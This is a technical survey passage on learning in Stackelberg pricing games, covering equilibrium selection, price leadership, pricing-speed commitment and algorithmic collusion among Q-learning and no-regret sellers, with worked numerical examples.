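Holding back is less attractive to impatient buyers, especially if the seller waits before using its data. In the worked example, a buyer with a discount factor of 0.95 profits most from a one-off reduction of about 2.5 units if its purchase affects the next price. If the purchase affects the price only 45 rounds later, the most profitable reduction falls to about 0.2 units, because a future gain is then worth only a tenth as much.

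A comparison in *No-Regret Learning for Stackelberg Equilibrium Computation in Newsvendor Pricing Games* includes a pricing algorithm by Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) for buyers who look ahead but discount the future. Its regret is of order √(T log T) plus a term that grows with 1/(1 − γ_F), where γ_F is the buyer's discount factor. Regret is therefore larger when buyers are more patient, as 1/(1 − γ_F) rises from 20 when γ_F is 0.95 to 100 when it is 0.99.

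A customer's incentive to influence the price also depends on its size. One household among thousands barely affects the seller's estimate, so it has little reason to go without power to lower next month's tariff. A company that manages thousands of batteries, or a group of customers acting together, might have a reason to hold back demand.

### When a leader wants steady prices

A leader that cares only about profit may prefer steady or changing prices, depending on how its followers learn. If buyers see each price and respond only to that price, changing it is useful mainly for learning about demand. Once the leader has learned enough, it should change the price only when costs or demand change. If buyers are mean-based and decide before seeing the price, the leader may profit from long periods of low prices followed by periods of high prices. In these pricing models, a steady price is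 best against patient buyers who think ahead and against buyers with the stronger protection that Braverman and colleagues describe.

A policy-gradient leader might not choose steady prices either. If it trained for profit against simulated mean-based buyers, and its policy could depend on time or past sales, it might learn to alternate between periods of low and high prices. PPO's limit on policy changes could slow this learning but would not remove the incentive to alternate. A large enough penalty for price changes could remove it, as could a rule that makes buyers' learning harder to exploit.

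One such rule is to publish each price before buyers decide. In the 1,200-round example, the buyers with values of 0.25 and 0.5 could then refuse to pay 1 as soon as the free period ended. This works only if a buyer's software uses the published price. A car charger that learns from past bills whether to run at 6 p.m., without checking the current tariff, could keep running at that hour long after the price had gone up.

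## Which equilibrium does learning select when there are several?

Most of the examples so far have a single equilibrium, so the only question is whether learning reaches it. Many pricing games have several, which can give the leader and its followers very different payoffs. This can happen when a single follower is indifferent between two responses, or when several followers can settle into different patterns at the same leader price. Repeated play adds more equilibria, because players can base their current choices on past play.

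### When the follower is indifferent

Suppose a seller with a unit cost of 2 can charge 5 or 8, and a buyer values one unit at 8. Each cell gives the seller's payoff and then the buyer's.

| | Buyer buys | Buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Price of 8 | 6, 0 | 0, 0 |

At a price of 8, the buyer gains nothing either way, so buying and refusing are both best responses. In a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the seller charges 8 and earns 6. In a *weak* Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties against the leader, so the seller charges 5 and earns 3. The weak version goes back to Leitmann's *On generalized Stackelberg strategies* (1978). *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) describes a compromise in which the follower favours the leader with probability θ. A price of 8 then earns 6θ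 on average, so the seller should charge it if θ is above one half.

A seller that can charge any price can avoid the tie by charging 7.99, which earns 5.99 for certain. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader that can randomise can do something similar in most games with finitely many actions. Unless some payoffs are exactly equal, the leader can get as close as it likes to the strong equilibrium payoff, however the follower breaks ties.

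The leader's commitment can still be fragile. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that in almost all games the leader's best commitment is unique and, if it involves randomising, the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. In Garrido-Merchán's coin-flip game, for example, the coin flip earns the leader 3.5 if the indifferent follower plays its second action, but only 1.5 if it plays its first. The leader can break the tie by playing its own second action 51% of the time, which earns it 3.49 if the follower responds optimally. But the follower then loses only 0.02 by choosing wrongly, so a learning follower could easily make that mistake.

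In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023), the leader prepares for the response that is worst for it among those that lower the follower's payoff by no more than a small amount. If that amount is 0.1, the leader in the coin-flip game should play its second action slightly more than 55% of the time. It then earns about 3.45, only slightly less than it would without this protection.

### Several equilibria among the followers

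Suppose an operator offers two households a shared battery that works only if both join. A working battery is worth 8 to each household, and a household that joins pays the fee even if the other does not join. At a fee of 5, each household gains 3 if both join, but a household that joins alone loses 5. Both joining and neither joining are therefore Nash equilibria. The operator earns 10 in the first and nothing in the second.

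A small discount does not solve this problem, because even at a fee of 0.01 neither household wants to join alone. The operator could instead pay one household 0.01 to join and charge the other almost 8. It would then earn nearly 8, about half of what it could earn if both households joined at a fee close to 8.

*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) points out that a single indifferent follower loses nothing by choosing the action the leader prefers, which makes the optimistic assumption reasonable. This argument does not extend to several followers, who may have to coordinate or may prefer different equilibria. The paper therefore studies a leader that plans for whichever of the followers' equilibria is worst for the leader.

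A learning leader may not settle if its followers keep switching between equilibria. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico, 2026) demonstrates this with two followers who have infinitely many equilibria for each choice by the leader. If the followers instead select an equilibrium by a consistent rule, a leader that ignores how its choice affects which one they select can settle at the wrong point.

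They have the leader add a small incentive to every follower's objective, which leaves only one equilibrium. The incentive shrinks toward zero as the leader learns, and its form determines which of the original equilibria the followers approach. In a simulated energy community with 13 members, the manager set hourly prices for trades between members and used the incentive to favour renewable generation and a low load on the grid. The guarantee requires the followers' equilibria to form a continuous range, so it does not cover the shared battery, where the households either both join or both stay out.

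### Repeated play

Suppose two sellers choose quantities, the price is 10 minus their total output, and each unit costs 2. In the one-period Nash equilibrium, each sells 2.67 units and earns 7.11. If each sold only 2 units, each would earn 8, but either could then earn 9 by selling 3 while the other still sold 2.

If the sellers meet repeatedly, they can punish overproduction by returning to the Nash quantities for two periods. A seller that cheats gains 1 immediately and then loses 0.89 in each of the next two, so selling 2 units each is an equilibrium if the discount factor is above about 0.67. Selling 2.67 units each in every period is also an equilibrium, and there are many others in between.

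### What decides the outcome in practice

Many convergence proofs cover only games in which there is nothing to select. He and colleagues assume unique best responses, and *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* assumes strong monotonicity. He and colleagues describe their assumption as the optimistic case, but the optimistic and pessimistic cases are the same if the follower never faces a tie. Proofs that rely on these assumptions don't show where learning ends in the shared battery game or in repeated competition between patient sellers.

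In those games, which equilibrium the players reach depends on the details of the learning algorithm. One such detail is smoothing, as when each household in the battery example follows a softmax policy. At a high temperature of 2.5, there is only one equilibrium, in which each household joins about 21% of the time at a fee of 5 and 79% of the time at a fee of 3. If the temperature gradually falls, the households end up staying out at a fee of 5 and joining at a fee of 3. The switch happens at a fee of 4, where a household breaks even by joining when the other is equally likely to join or stay out.

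With little smoothing, the starting point matters more. A household wants to join if it thinks the probability that the other will join is above the fee divided by 8. Suppose each household initially puts this probability at 50%. If the operator resets the households to this expectation for every fee it tries, as in the Stackelberg POMDP, they join only at fees below 4, so the operator earns less than 8. If it starts with a fee of 3, waits for both to join and then raises the fee gradually, they stay until the fee reaches 8, so the operator can earn almost 16. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) studies these two procedures in machine learning, where they are called cold start and warm start, respectively.

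Step sizes can also decide the outcome. Suppose the fee is 5, so a household wants to join if the other joins more than 62.5% of the time. If the first household joins 90% of the time and the second 30%, the first starts joining less often and the second more often. If the second learns much faster, it passes 62.5% while the first is still above that level, and both end up joining. If the first learns much faster, both end up staying out.

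### A learning rule with a predictable selection

In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu analyse a learning rule for which they can work out the selected equilibrium. Learning takes place in epochs, each consisting of many rounds:

1. Each player holds a belief about how the others behave in each state, and plays a softmax best response to it throughout the epoch.
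2. At the end of the epoch, each player decides at random whether to test its belief. The test compares the belief with what the player observed, which may be only noisy signals of the others' actions.
3. If the test rejects the belief, the player draws a new one at random.
4. If the belief passes, the player usually keeps it but sometimes explores by drawing a new one anyway. The probability of exploring is ξ^f(V), where ξ is between 0 and 1, V is the player's expected discounted payoff, and f is a positive, increasing function.

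A player therefore explores less as its payoff rises. With ξ = 0.1, a player whose transformed value f(V) is 2 explores after 1% of the tests its belief passes, and a player whose transformed value is 3 explores after 0.1%.

Because of this exploration, play never settles permanently. Wang and Wu ask where the players spend their time as ξ approaches zero, which makes both exploration and testing errors very rare. An outcome is *stochastically stable* if its share of epochs stays above zero in this limit, a concept from Peyton Young's 1993 work on how conventions evolve. Their first theorem shows that the stochastically stable outcomes are approximate Nash equilibria, because players' tests eventually reveal false beliefs. Among all outcomes with nearly correct beliefs, the stochastically stable ones have the highest minimum transformed value across players.

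The worst-off player matters most because a single player can end an outcome by exploring. When one player explores and changes its behaviour, the others' beliefs can fail their tests. Everyone then draws new beliefs, and play can move to any other equilibrium. How long an outcome lasts therefore depends mainly on the player most likely to explore, which is the one with the lowest transformed value.

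Suppose one equilibrium gives two players 5 and 2, another gives them 3 each, and f(V) = V. With ξ = 0.1, the chance that someone explores after both players' beliefs pass is about 1% in the unequal equilibrium and 0.2% in the equal one, so the equal one lasts about five times as long. With ξ = 0.01, it lasts about 50 times as long. As ξ approaches zero, the players spend almost all their time in the equal equilibrium, although its total payoff is lower.

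Yang and Wu's *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), an earlier paper on one-shot games, applies a similar rule to the stag hunt. Two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. The rule selects the stag, because the worst-off hunter then gets 4 instead of 3. Softmax learning with a gradually falling temperature would select the hare, because hunting a stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so more than 75% of the time.

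The choice of f can also favour one player. In another of Yang and Wu's examples, two people get nothing unless they go out together. The first gets 2 from the opera and 1 from football, and the second gets the reverse. If both use f(V) = V, both outings are stochastically stable. If the second player switches to f(V) = V − 0.1, the lower of the two players' transformed payoffs is 0.9 at the opera and 1 at football, so only football remains stable. A player can therefore gain by being slightly harder to satisfy. If pricing software worked this way, each seller would have a reason to make its software explore more readily than its rivals'.

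### Memory and collusion

Wang and Wu also study repeated games in which players base their actions on the last L public signals. Their second theorem shows that, with the same learning settings, a longer memory never lowers the selected minimum value. Players can always ignore the oldest signal, so a longer memory keeps every outcome that was possible with a shorter one, and it can add new ones. In the two-seller example, returning to the Nash quantities for one period lowers a cheating seller's profit by at most 0.89, less than the 1 it gained by cheating, but the loss from two periods can outweigh the gain. The theorem is about the payoffs players expect given their beliefs, so actual profits could fall slightly.

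Their third theorem applies this to repeated Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities and see noisy signals of each other's output. It shows that every stochastically stable outcome is collusive under these conditions:

- the one-period game has a Nash equilibrium in which any firm that changed its output would lose profit, and some other combination of outputs gives every firm more;
- the firms are patient enough, remember enough periods and receive accurate enough signals to deter cheating;
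- all firms use the same function f, and the smoothing, the tolerance of the tests and the gaps between possible beliefs are small enough.

The proof constructs an equilibrium with temporary punishments, like the one in the two-seller example, in which every firm earns more than the lowest one-period Nash profit. Since the rule selects the outcome with the highest minimum value, the lowest-earning firm must do about as well or better in the selected outcome. This rules out permanent competition, even though no firm tries to maximise joint profit. If the firms' costs differ, however, a firm with a high Nash profit could still earn less than that profit. If the firms are identical and sharing output equally maximises joint profit, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. In the example, each seller's profit would rise from 7.11 to almost 8.

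### How far the result applies

Wang and Wu call collusion inevitable under these conditions, but it could take extremely long to arrive. Suppose that in the two-seller example f(V) is the average profit per period and both sellers test their beliefs after nearly every epoch. If testing errors are negligible, the outcomes last about this long on average:

| ξ | Competitive outcome | Collusive outcome |
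|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69 epochs | 128 epochs |
| 0.1 | 6.5 million epochs | 50 million epochs |

Sellers that explore often soon leave the competitive outcome, but they also often leave the collusive one. Rarer exploration gives the collusive outcome a much greater advantage, but sellers that start out competing may then keep competing for longer than any real market lasts.

Wang and Wu acknowledge that the learning rule requires firms to have a model of the market and to coordinate their epochs and restarts, and that the number of possible histories grows quickly with memory. If two firms each have ten possible outputs and observe them without noise, there are 10,000 possible histories of two periods and 1,000,000 of three. Q-learning and PPO sellers do not learn this way, so the theorem does not predict the prices they reach in simulations. Wang and Wu also cite learning rules that select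 the equilibrium with the highest total payoff instead of the one with the highest minimum payoff. They prove the collusion result only for games in which firms choose quantities, although their first two theorems cover price-setting games with finitely many prices.

All players in the model also move simultaneously, with no leader. The collusion theorem can still apply to the followers of a leader that keeps its price fixed. Suppose a supplier with a unit cost of 2 charges two retailers a wholesale price of 6, and demand is the same as in the two-seller example. In their one-period Nash equilibrium, the retailers sell 2.67 units in total at a retail price of 7.33, and the supplier earns 10.67. If the retailers learn to act as a joint monopoly, they sell 2 units at a price of 8, and the supplier earns only 8. The supplier's best wholesale price is 6 in both cases, so it cannot recover the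 loss by changing its price. The theorem does not cover a supplier that keeps adjusting its price while the retailers learn.

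## Does committing first raise prices without collusion?

In Wang and Wu's model, sellers earn more than competitive profits because they remember past play and can punish each other. Prices can also exceed the Nash level without memory or punishment. If one seller commits to a high price and its rival best-responds, both can charge more than if they had chosen at the same time.

### A duopoly with a price leader

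Suppose two sellers of similar products have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p_i + p_j units, where p_i is its own price and p_j is its rival's. Each seller's profit is p_i(12 − 2p_i + p_j), so its best response is to charge 3 + p_j/4.

| | First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choice | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
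| First seller leads | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.14 | 33.15 | 0.16 |
| Joint monopoly | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 1 |

At the Nash price of 4, neither seller gains from a small price increase if its rival's price stays the same. But a leader knows that the follower will raise its price by a quarter as much, which sends some customers back to the leader. After the follower responds, the leader's profit is p(15 − 1.75p), which is highest when p is 4.29. The average collusion index is then 0.16, although the sellers have no agreement and the follower is only maximising its own profit for the period.

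The follower gains more than the leader. *Endogenous Price Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2004) gives a short proof for identical firms, which these numbers illustrate. If both sellers charged 4.29, each would earn 33.06. The follower instead undercuts the leader slightly and earns 33.15. The leader loses some sales and earns 32.14, still more than the 32 it could have earned by committing to a price of 4.

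Esther Gal-Or's *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (1985) links the more profitable position to the slope of the best responses. In the duopoly, each seller's best price rises with its rival's, so prices are *strategic complements*. When sellers choose quantities, the best response usually slopes the other way. In the earlier quantity example, where each seller earns 7.11 in the Nash equilibrium, a leader would sell 4 units and earn 8, while the follower would sell 2 and earn 4. The price would fall from 4.67 to 4, so committing first does not always raise prices. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) shows that, under fairly general conditions, the follower in a symmetric duopoly earns either more than the leader or less than it would with simultaneous choices.

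Amir and Stepanova prove in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* that large cost differences can reverse the follower's advantage. If the second seller had a unit cost of 8, the first would earn 51.57 by leading and 51.44 by following. With smaller differences, both sellers would rather follow than lead, but would rather lead than choose prices simultaneously. Van Damme and Hurkens conclude that when each seller can either commit early or wait, the one with lower costs will lead, because it gains less from following and so has less reason to risk that both wait.

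Whether learning sellers reach the leader's price depends on which gradient each one follows. If both follow their partial gradients, both prices settle at 4, however slowly one of them learns. If a slow seller follows its total derivative and its fast rival follows the partial gradient, the slow seller settles at 4.29 and the fast one at 4.07. If both follow total derivatives, each wrongly expects the other to match a quarter of any price change. Both prices settle at 4.36 and each seller earns 33.32, so both gain from the mistake.

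### Fast software makes a firm the follower

A seller has little reason to expect a rival to keep its price high if the rival can change it at any time. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, argue that differences in pricing technology can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. A firm that can update its price only once a week is committed to that price for a week. A rival with faster software can respond within hours, so it becomes the follower.

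In their model, the fast firm always charges its best response to the slow firm's price. The slow firm chooses its price to maximise

(1 − α) × (profit at the rival's current price) + α × (profit after the rival has responded),

where α is the weight of sales that come after the fast firm's first chance to respond. If customers arrive evenly and discounting is negligible, a rival that can set its price n times per period gives α = (n − 1)/n. When n is 1, the firms choose simultaneously. As n grows, the outcome approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium.

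In the duopoly above, the slow seller charges 60/(15 − α). If its rival updates twice as often, the slow seller charges 4.14 and the rival 4.03. If the rival updates daily and the slow seller weekly, the slow seller charges 4.24. This is close to the full leader's price of 4.29, so hourly updates by the rival would raise the slow seller's price little further.

The effect is much larger in Brown and MacKay's example, where each firm sells 1 − p_i + p_j units over the relevant range and has no costs. With simultaneous choices, both charge 1 and earn 1. If one firm can respond instantly, the slow firm charges 1.50 and earns 1.125, while the fast one charges 1.25 and earns about 1.56. A joint monopoly would charge 1.50 for both products and earn 1.50 on each. The collusion index is therefore about 0.69, and the fast firm earns more than half of the joint monopoly profit. Price increases are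 more attractive in this example because the rival raises its price by half as much and all customers who leave one firm go to the other.

The firms have a reason to choose different speeds, because equal speeds bring back the Nash prices. When one firm in the example can update twice as often as the other, the slow firm earns 1.08 and the fast firm earns 1.21. If both are slow, either would pay up to 21% of its profit for faster software. If both are fast, either would pay up to 8% of its profit to become slower, even though this would help its rival more.

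The model predicts that faster firms charge less, and Brown and MacKay found this pattern in the prices of allergy drugs at five American online retailers. In the 2021 version of the paper, they fitted a model to this market and estimated that differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. These figures depend on the model of competition they assumed. The retailers may also charge different prices because their customers differ.

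### When both sellers' software reacts

Prices can rise even when both firms' software is equally fast, if both commit to rules that respond to each other's prices. Suppose each seller in the first duopoly uses software that always charges the best response to the other's latest price. Both prices then settle at 4. But either seller could earn more by fixing its price at 4.29 and letting the other's software respond. Brown and MacKay conclude that when firms compete by choosing pricing rules, two best-response rules are not generally an equilibrium.

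Other simple rules can keep prices above the competitive level. Suppose each seller charges 2 plus 60% of its rival's price. The only price consistent with both rules is 5, which gives each seller a profit of 35 and a collusion index of 0.75. Neither seller can gain by changing its own rule, because a seller that charges p knows its rival will charge 2 + 0.6p, so it earns p(14 − 1.4p), which is highest at p = 5. The rules do not use the history of prices, but they discourage undercutting because the rival would immediately cut its own price by 60% as much.

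Brown and MacKay show that linear rules can make almost any pair of prices consistent with these incentives, including prices below the Nash level. They think higher prices are more likely, partly because low prices require a rule that cuts a firm's price when its rival raises its own. In their simulation, firms tried random changes to their rules and kept those that increased profit. Prices generally ended above the Nash level.

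Fully monopolistic prices are harder to support than the paper suggests. In the first duopoly, rules that support a price of 6 would have to match every change in the rival's price exactly. Two such rules are consistent with any common price, so they do not determine the price the sellers charge. Rules that match slightly less than the full change can still support prices just below 6.

### A learning algorithm as the first move

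So far, at least one firm has chosen its commitment with its rival's response in mind. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a first mover that may not know it will have a rival. This seller, called the learner in the paper, installs a no-regret algorithm and leaves it running. A second seller, called the optimiser, then enters the market and looks for a profitable way to price against the algorithm.

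The two sellers offer identical products and have no costs. Prices run from 1/k to 1 in steps of 1/k, and the cheaper seller serves the whole market. Total demand is one unit per round whatever the price, so a monopolist would charge 1. Every one-period Nash equilibrium price is at most 2/k, which is 0.02 if there are 100 possible prices.

The optimiser can raise prices far above this level without responding to anything the learner does:

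1. In each round, the optimiser draws a price at random, with every possible price equally likely.
2. The learner faces the same distribution every time, so its no-regret guarantee forces it to charge a best response in almost every round. With a fine grid, a price of p is the lower one with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. The learner therefore charges about 1/2 and earns 1/4.
3. The optimiser undercuts this price in half of the rounds, at an average price of 1/4, so it earns about 1/8.

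Buyers then pay 3/8 on average, even though the optimiser chooses its prices blindly. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use rougher estimates in their proof, which guarantees the optimiser 6/625 per round, or about 1% of monopoly revenue. This guarantee matters for the theorem because it does not shrink as the grid becomes finer, while the Nash price falls toward zero.

The learner also benefits from any policy that is profitable for the optimiser. If the optimiser earns c per round on average, it must have charged at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner could have charged c/2 throughout and earned at least (c/2) × (c/2) × 1/2 = c²/8, where the last factor allows for ties. Its no-regret guarantee ensures that it earns at least about this much. Any optimiser that does at least as well as random pricing therefore leaves both sellers with a constant fraction of monopoly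 revenue. With the proven value of c, however, the learner is guaranteed only about 0.001% of monopoly revenue.

The optimiser can do much better by choosing the best fixed distribution. With a very fine grid, the optimiser never charges less than 1/e, or about 0.37, and charges more than p with probability 1/(ep) for any p between 1/e and 1. The learner then earns 1/e at every price in this range. The optimiser prefers the learner to charge as much as possible, and a tiny change to the distribution can make a price just below 1 the learner's best response.

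The optimiser charges the top price in 37% of rounds, which is when the learner makes its sales. In the other 63%, the optimiser is cheaper and sells at an average price of about 0.58. Each seller earns about 0.37 per round, so buyers pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same pattern by computing the best distribution for grids of up to 200 prices.

These numbers rely heavily on the assumption of fixed demand. If buyers left the market as prices rose, the sellers would lose sales by charging close to 1, and the proof does not cover this case. The paper extends the result to a model in which the more expensive seller keeps some customers, but total demand is still fixed. In that model, the guarantee for random pricing is 1/128 of monopoly revenue. The model's Nash prices are low only if buyers are very sensitive to price differences, so high prices are less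 surprising when buyers are less sensitive.

The optimiser's fixed distribution cannot contain a threat, because it does not depend on the learner's prices. If the learner's algorithm also has no swap regret, neither seller can gain a significant amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore suggest that definitions of algorithmic collusion that require threats may be too narrow.

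### When both sellers keep learning

Prices can fall to the competitive level if both sellers use mean-based algorithms, such as exponential weights. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this by working down from the top of the price grid. The highest price would always have earned less against the rival's past prices than some lower price, so both algorithms eventually stop using it. The same argument then applies to the next-highest price, and so on until only prices near the Nash level remain.

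This process may take an extremely long time. The proof allows each step to take k³ times as long as the previous one, where k is the number of prices, so the total is on the order of k^(3k) × √(T log k) rounds, where T is the planned length of play. With only 20 prices, k^(3k) is about 10^78. This is an upper bound, so real algorithms may converge much sooner, but the theorem does not show that they do so within a market's lifetime. Convergence also requires more than the no-regret property. The paper cites work by Nadav and Piliouras (2010) that implies some pairs of no-regret algorithms can sustain high prices in this game.

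### Which seller is the leader?

The learner installs its algorithm first, but the algorithm then adapts to the optimiser's prices. The optimiser enters later but commits to a fixed distribution of prices, so it is the leader of the one-period game and the learner is the follower.

The optimiser can therefore obtain the Stackelberg leader's payoff even though it arrived second. If the learner's algorithm has no swap regret, the optimiser cannot exploit it as a leader can exploit the mean-based followers described earlier. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) shows that, against such a learner, the optimiser does best in the long run by playing the leader's one-period strategy every round.

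The leader does not always earn more than the follower, though. Suppose one seller in the first duopoly installs a no-regret algorithm, and the other studies it and maximises its own profit against it by charging 4.29 in every round. The algorithm learns to charge 4.07. Its owner earns 33.15, while the leader earns 32.14.

### Choosing how fast to learn

A firm can also commit by choosing how quickly its algorithm learns. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms that each choose a learning speed once and then leave their algorithms to run. The algorithms follow their partial gradients, and the firms care about profits throughout the run but discount later ones. In the paper's example, each firm can charge a high or a low price. Each cell gives the first firm's payoff, then the second's.

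| | Second firm charges high price | Second firm charges low price |
|---|---|---|
| First firm charges high price | 8, 8 | −3, 9 |
| First firm charges low price | 9, −3 | −1, −1 |

The low price is always the better choice, so the algorithms end up charging it at any positive learning speeds. But the benefit of switching to it depends on the rival. A firm gains 1 by cutting its price when its rival's is high, and 2 when its rival's is low. If x and y are the probabilities that the two firms charge the high price, and γ₁ and γ₂ are their learning speeds, the probabilities fall according to

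dx/dt = −(γ₁/2)(2 − y)

dy/dt = −(γ₂/2)(2 − x).

A firm that learns faster cuts its price sooner, which makes its rival's price fall faster too. The firm gains from the cut but has less time to profit from its rival's high price.

Suppose both firms start by charging the high price with probability 0.9, the discount rate is 1, and the second firm's speed is 1. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues find that the first firm's best speed is about 0.908. If both firms choose their speeds, the numerical results suggest an equilibrium with speeds of about 0.479. The following table gives the first firm's discounted average payoff, calculated from the equations above.

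| First firm's speed | Second firm's speed | Time until both always charge the low price | First firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate switch | 1 | 0.90 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 2.517 |
| 0.908 | 1 | 1.29 | 2.518 |
| 0.479 | 0.479 | 2.50 | 4.29 |

A firm gains almost nothing by slowing down from 1 to 0.908 if its rival does not. When both are slow, they gain much more because high prices last about twice as long. In every case, the long-run price is fully competitive and each firm's payoff eventually falls to −1, so a test based only on where the algorithms settle would miss these profits.

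The result depends on strategic complements, which here means that a firm gains more from cutting its price when its rival's price is already low. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues associate this with capacity limits, loyal customers and markets that can tip toward one firm. If a firm gains more by undercutting a high-price rival, prices are strategic substitutes. For example, if the payoff of 9 in the table rose to 12, a firm would gain 4 by undercutting a high price and still gain 2 by matching a low one. Learning faster would then slow the rival's price cuts, so each firm would always want to learn faster. There would be no equilibrium in learning speeds unless technology set a maximum, in which case both firms would choose that maximum.

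Strategic complements alone do not guarantee slow learning. The paper's theorem also requires that a low-price firm loses enough when its rival switches from the high price to the low one. In the example, this loss is 10, five times the gain from matching a low price. If the sellers in the first duopoly had to choose between prices of 4 and 6, their prices would also be strategic complements, but the loss and the gain would both be 8, a ratio too low for the theorem to apply. Even when the ratio is high enough, the theorem covers only some starting points.

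The firms must also keep their chosen learning speeds for the whole transition. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that the equilibrium speed is proportional to the discount rate, so more patient firms learn more slowly. In the example, the transition lasts about 2.5 divided by the discount rate, or about 25 years if firms discount profits at 10% a year. Most firms would probably replace or retune their pricing software long before then.

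## Do reinforcement-learning sellers drift toward collusive prices?

In most of the examples so far, a firm raised prices by choosing a commitment or a learning speed, but prices may also rise when firms just install learning software and leave it running. In simulations, sellers that use ordinary Q-learning usually end up charging well above the Nash price. The results for policy gradients conflict. PPO sellers priced near the Nash level in one study and earned close to monopoly profits in another. Nearly all of these sellers set prices simultaneously, so the results apply only indirectly to markets with a leader.

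### The first experiments

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning sellers compete in the standard demand model with a Nash price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. In the baseline, two sellers choose simultaneously from 15 prices, and each remembers both prices from the last period. This gives 225 states, so each seller estimates 3,375 values. The sellers often choose prices at random at first, then do so less over time. Each experiment has 1,000 sessions, and a session ends when neither seller's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods.

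Prices typically settled far above the Nash price but somewhat below the monopoly price. If one seller cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Three or four sellers still colluded substantially, though less than two sellers did.

Calvano and colleagues stress the punishments because high prices alone can result from a failure to learn. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), Q-learners that could not remember past actions, and therefore could not punish, restricted output even more than Q-learners with memory.

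In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2018, journal version 2021), Klein let two Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices. Each price stays fixed for two periods, so the rival can respond before the seller can change it. This is the closest of the early designs to a leader-follower game, but the sellers swap roles every period. Each seller bases its price only on its rival's current price, so with 15 possible prices it would need to estimate just 225 values.

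When only a few prices were available, Klein's sellers often reached equilibria in which they punished price cuts. As the number of prices grew, they more often ended up in cycles, gradually undercutting each other until one jumped back to a high price. These cycles were generally not equilibria, but they kept the average price above the competitive level, so supracompetitive prices are not necessarily a stable signal.

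Such learning can be very slow. Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed on the order of a million periods, or about 114 years if they changed prices hourly, although their prices started to rise much earlier. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, explains part of the delay. Visiting each of the 3,375 entries 20 times takes 67,500 periods even if every price is random, and a seller cannot learn to collude with a rival that prices at random.

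*Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. It also criticizes the experiments for committing competitors to the same algorithm. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) found that sellers with different learning settings rarely reach an outcome in which all earn supracompetitive profits.

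### How Q-learning locks in a high price

Suppose the two sellers in the duopoly from the previous section can charge only 4 or 6. Each cell lists the first seller's profit, then the second's.

| | Second seller charges 6 | Second seller charges 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First seller charges 6 | 36, 36 | 24, 40 |
| First seller charges 4 | 40, 24 | 32, 32 |

In any single period, 4 is the better price whatever the rival does, but a Q-learner learns this only by trying it. Suppose both sellers remember last period's prices, start with all their estimates at zero, and use a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95. If both happen to charge 6 in the first two periods, each seller's estimate is then 5.4 for charging 6 again and zero for charging 4. With a softmax temperature of 1, each repeats the price of 6 with a probability of 99.5%. As both keep charging 6, the estimate for that price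 climbs toward 36/(1 − 0.95) = 720. If experimentation ends before either seller has tried 4, neither learns that a cut would earn 40.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove a general version of this. Sellers charge a price p_C forever once experimentation ends if two conditions hold for each of them:

- p_C has the highest estimated value, both after the last prices of the experimentation period and after a period in which everyone charged p_C;
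- after everyone has charged p_C, no other price has an estimated value above π_C/(1 − δ), where π_C is the profit when everyone charges p_C and δ is the discount factor.

Both conditions concern the sellers' estimates, so they can hold even if undercutting would be profitable. Once both hold, the sellers never revise their estimates for the other prices.

Chica and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability of this outcome when all estimates start at zero. The bound covers only the case in which every seller charges p_C throughout the experimentation period. In the example, it is about 6.2% for a price of 6 and 6.1% for a price of 4, so the first few random choices can lock in either price. With 15 prices, the bound is at most 1 in 50,625, because both sellers must pick p_C by chance twice. The theorem proves that lock-in can happen but doesn't show how often it does. Random initial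 estimates can also decide the outcome.

Sellers that experiment for longer are more likely to learn what happens after a price cut. Something else must then sustain high prices, such as a rival that has learned to punish cuts. Chica and colleagues show that sellers' estimates can support a strategy of returning permanently to the competitive price after any cut, which is an equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough. Charging 6 whatever happens is not an equilibrium, because either seller could gain by undercutting.

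### How value estimates can rise together

Lock-in occurs only once sellers stop experimenting. Banchio and Mantegazza describe another mechanism, *spontaneous coupling*, that can operate while sellers still experiment occasionally. It works through correlated errors in the two sellers' estimates.

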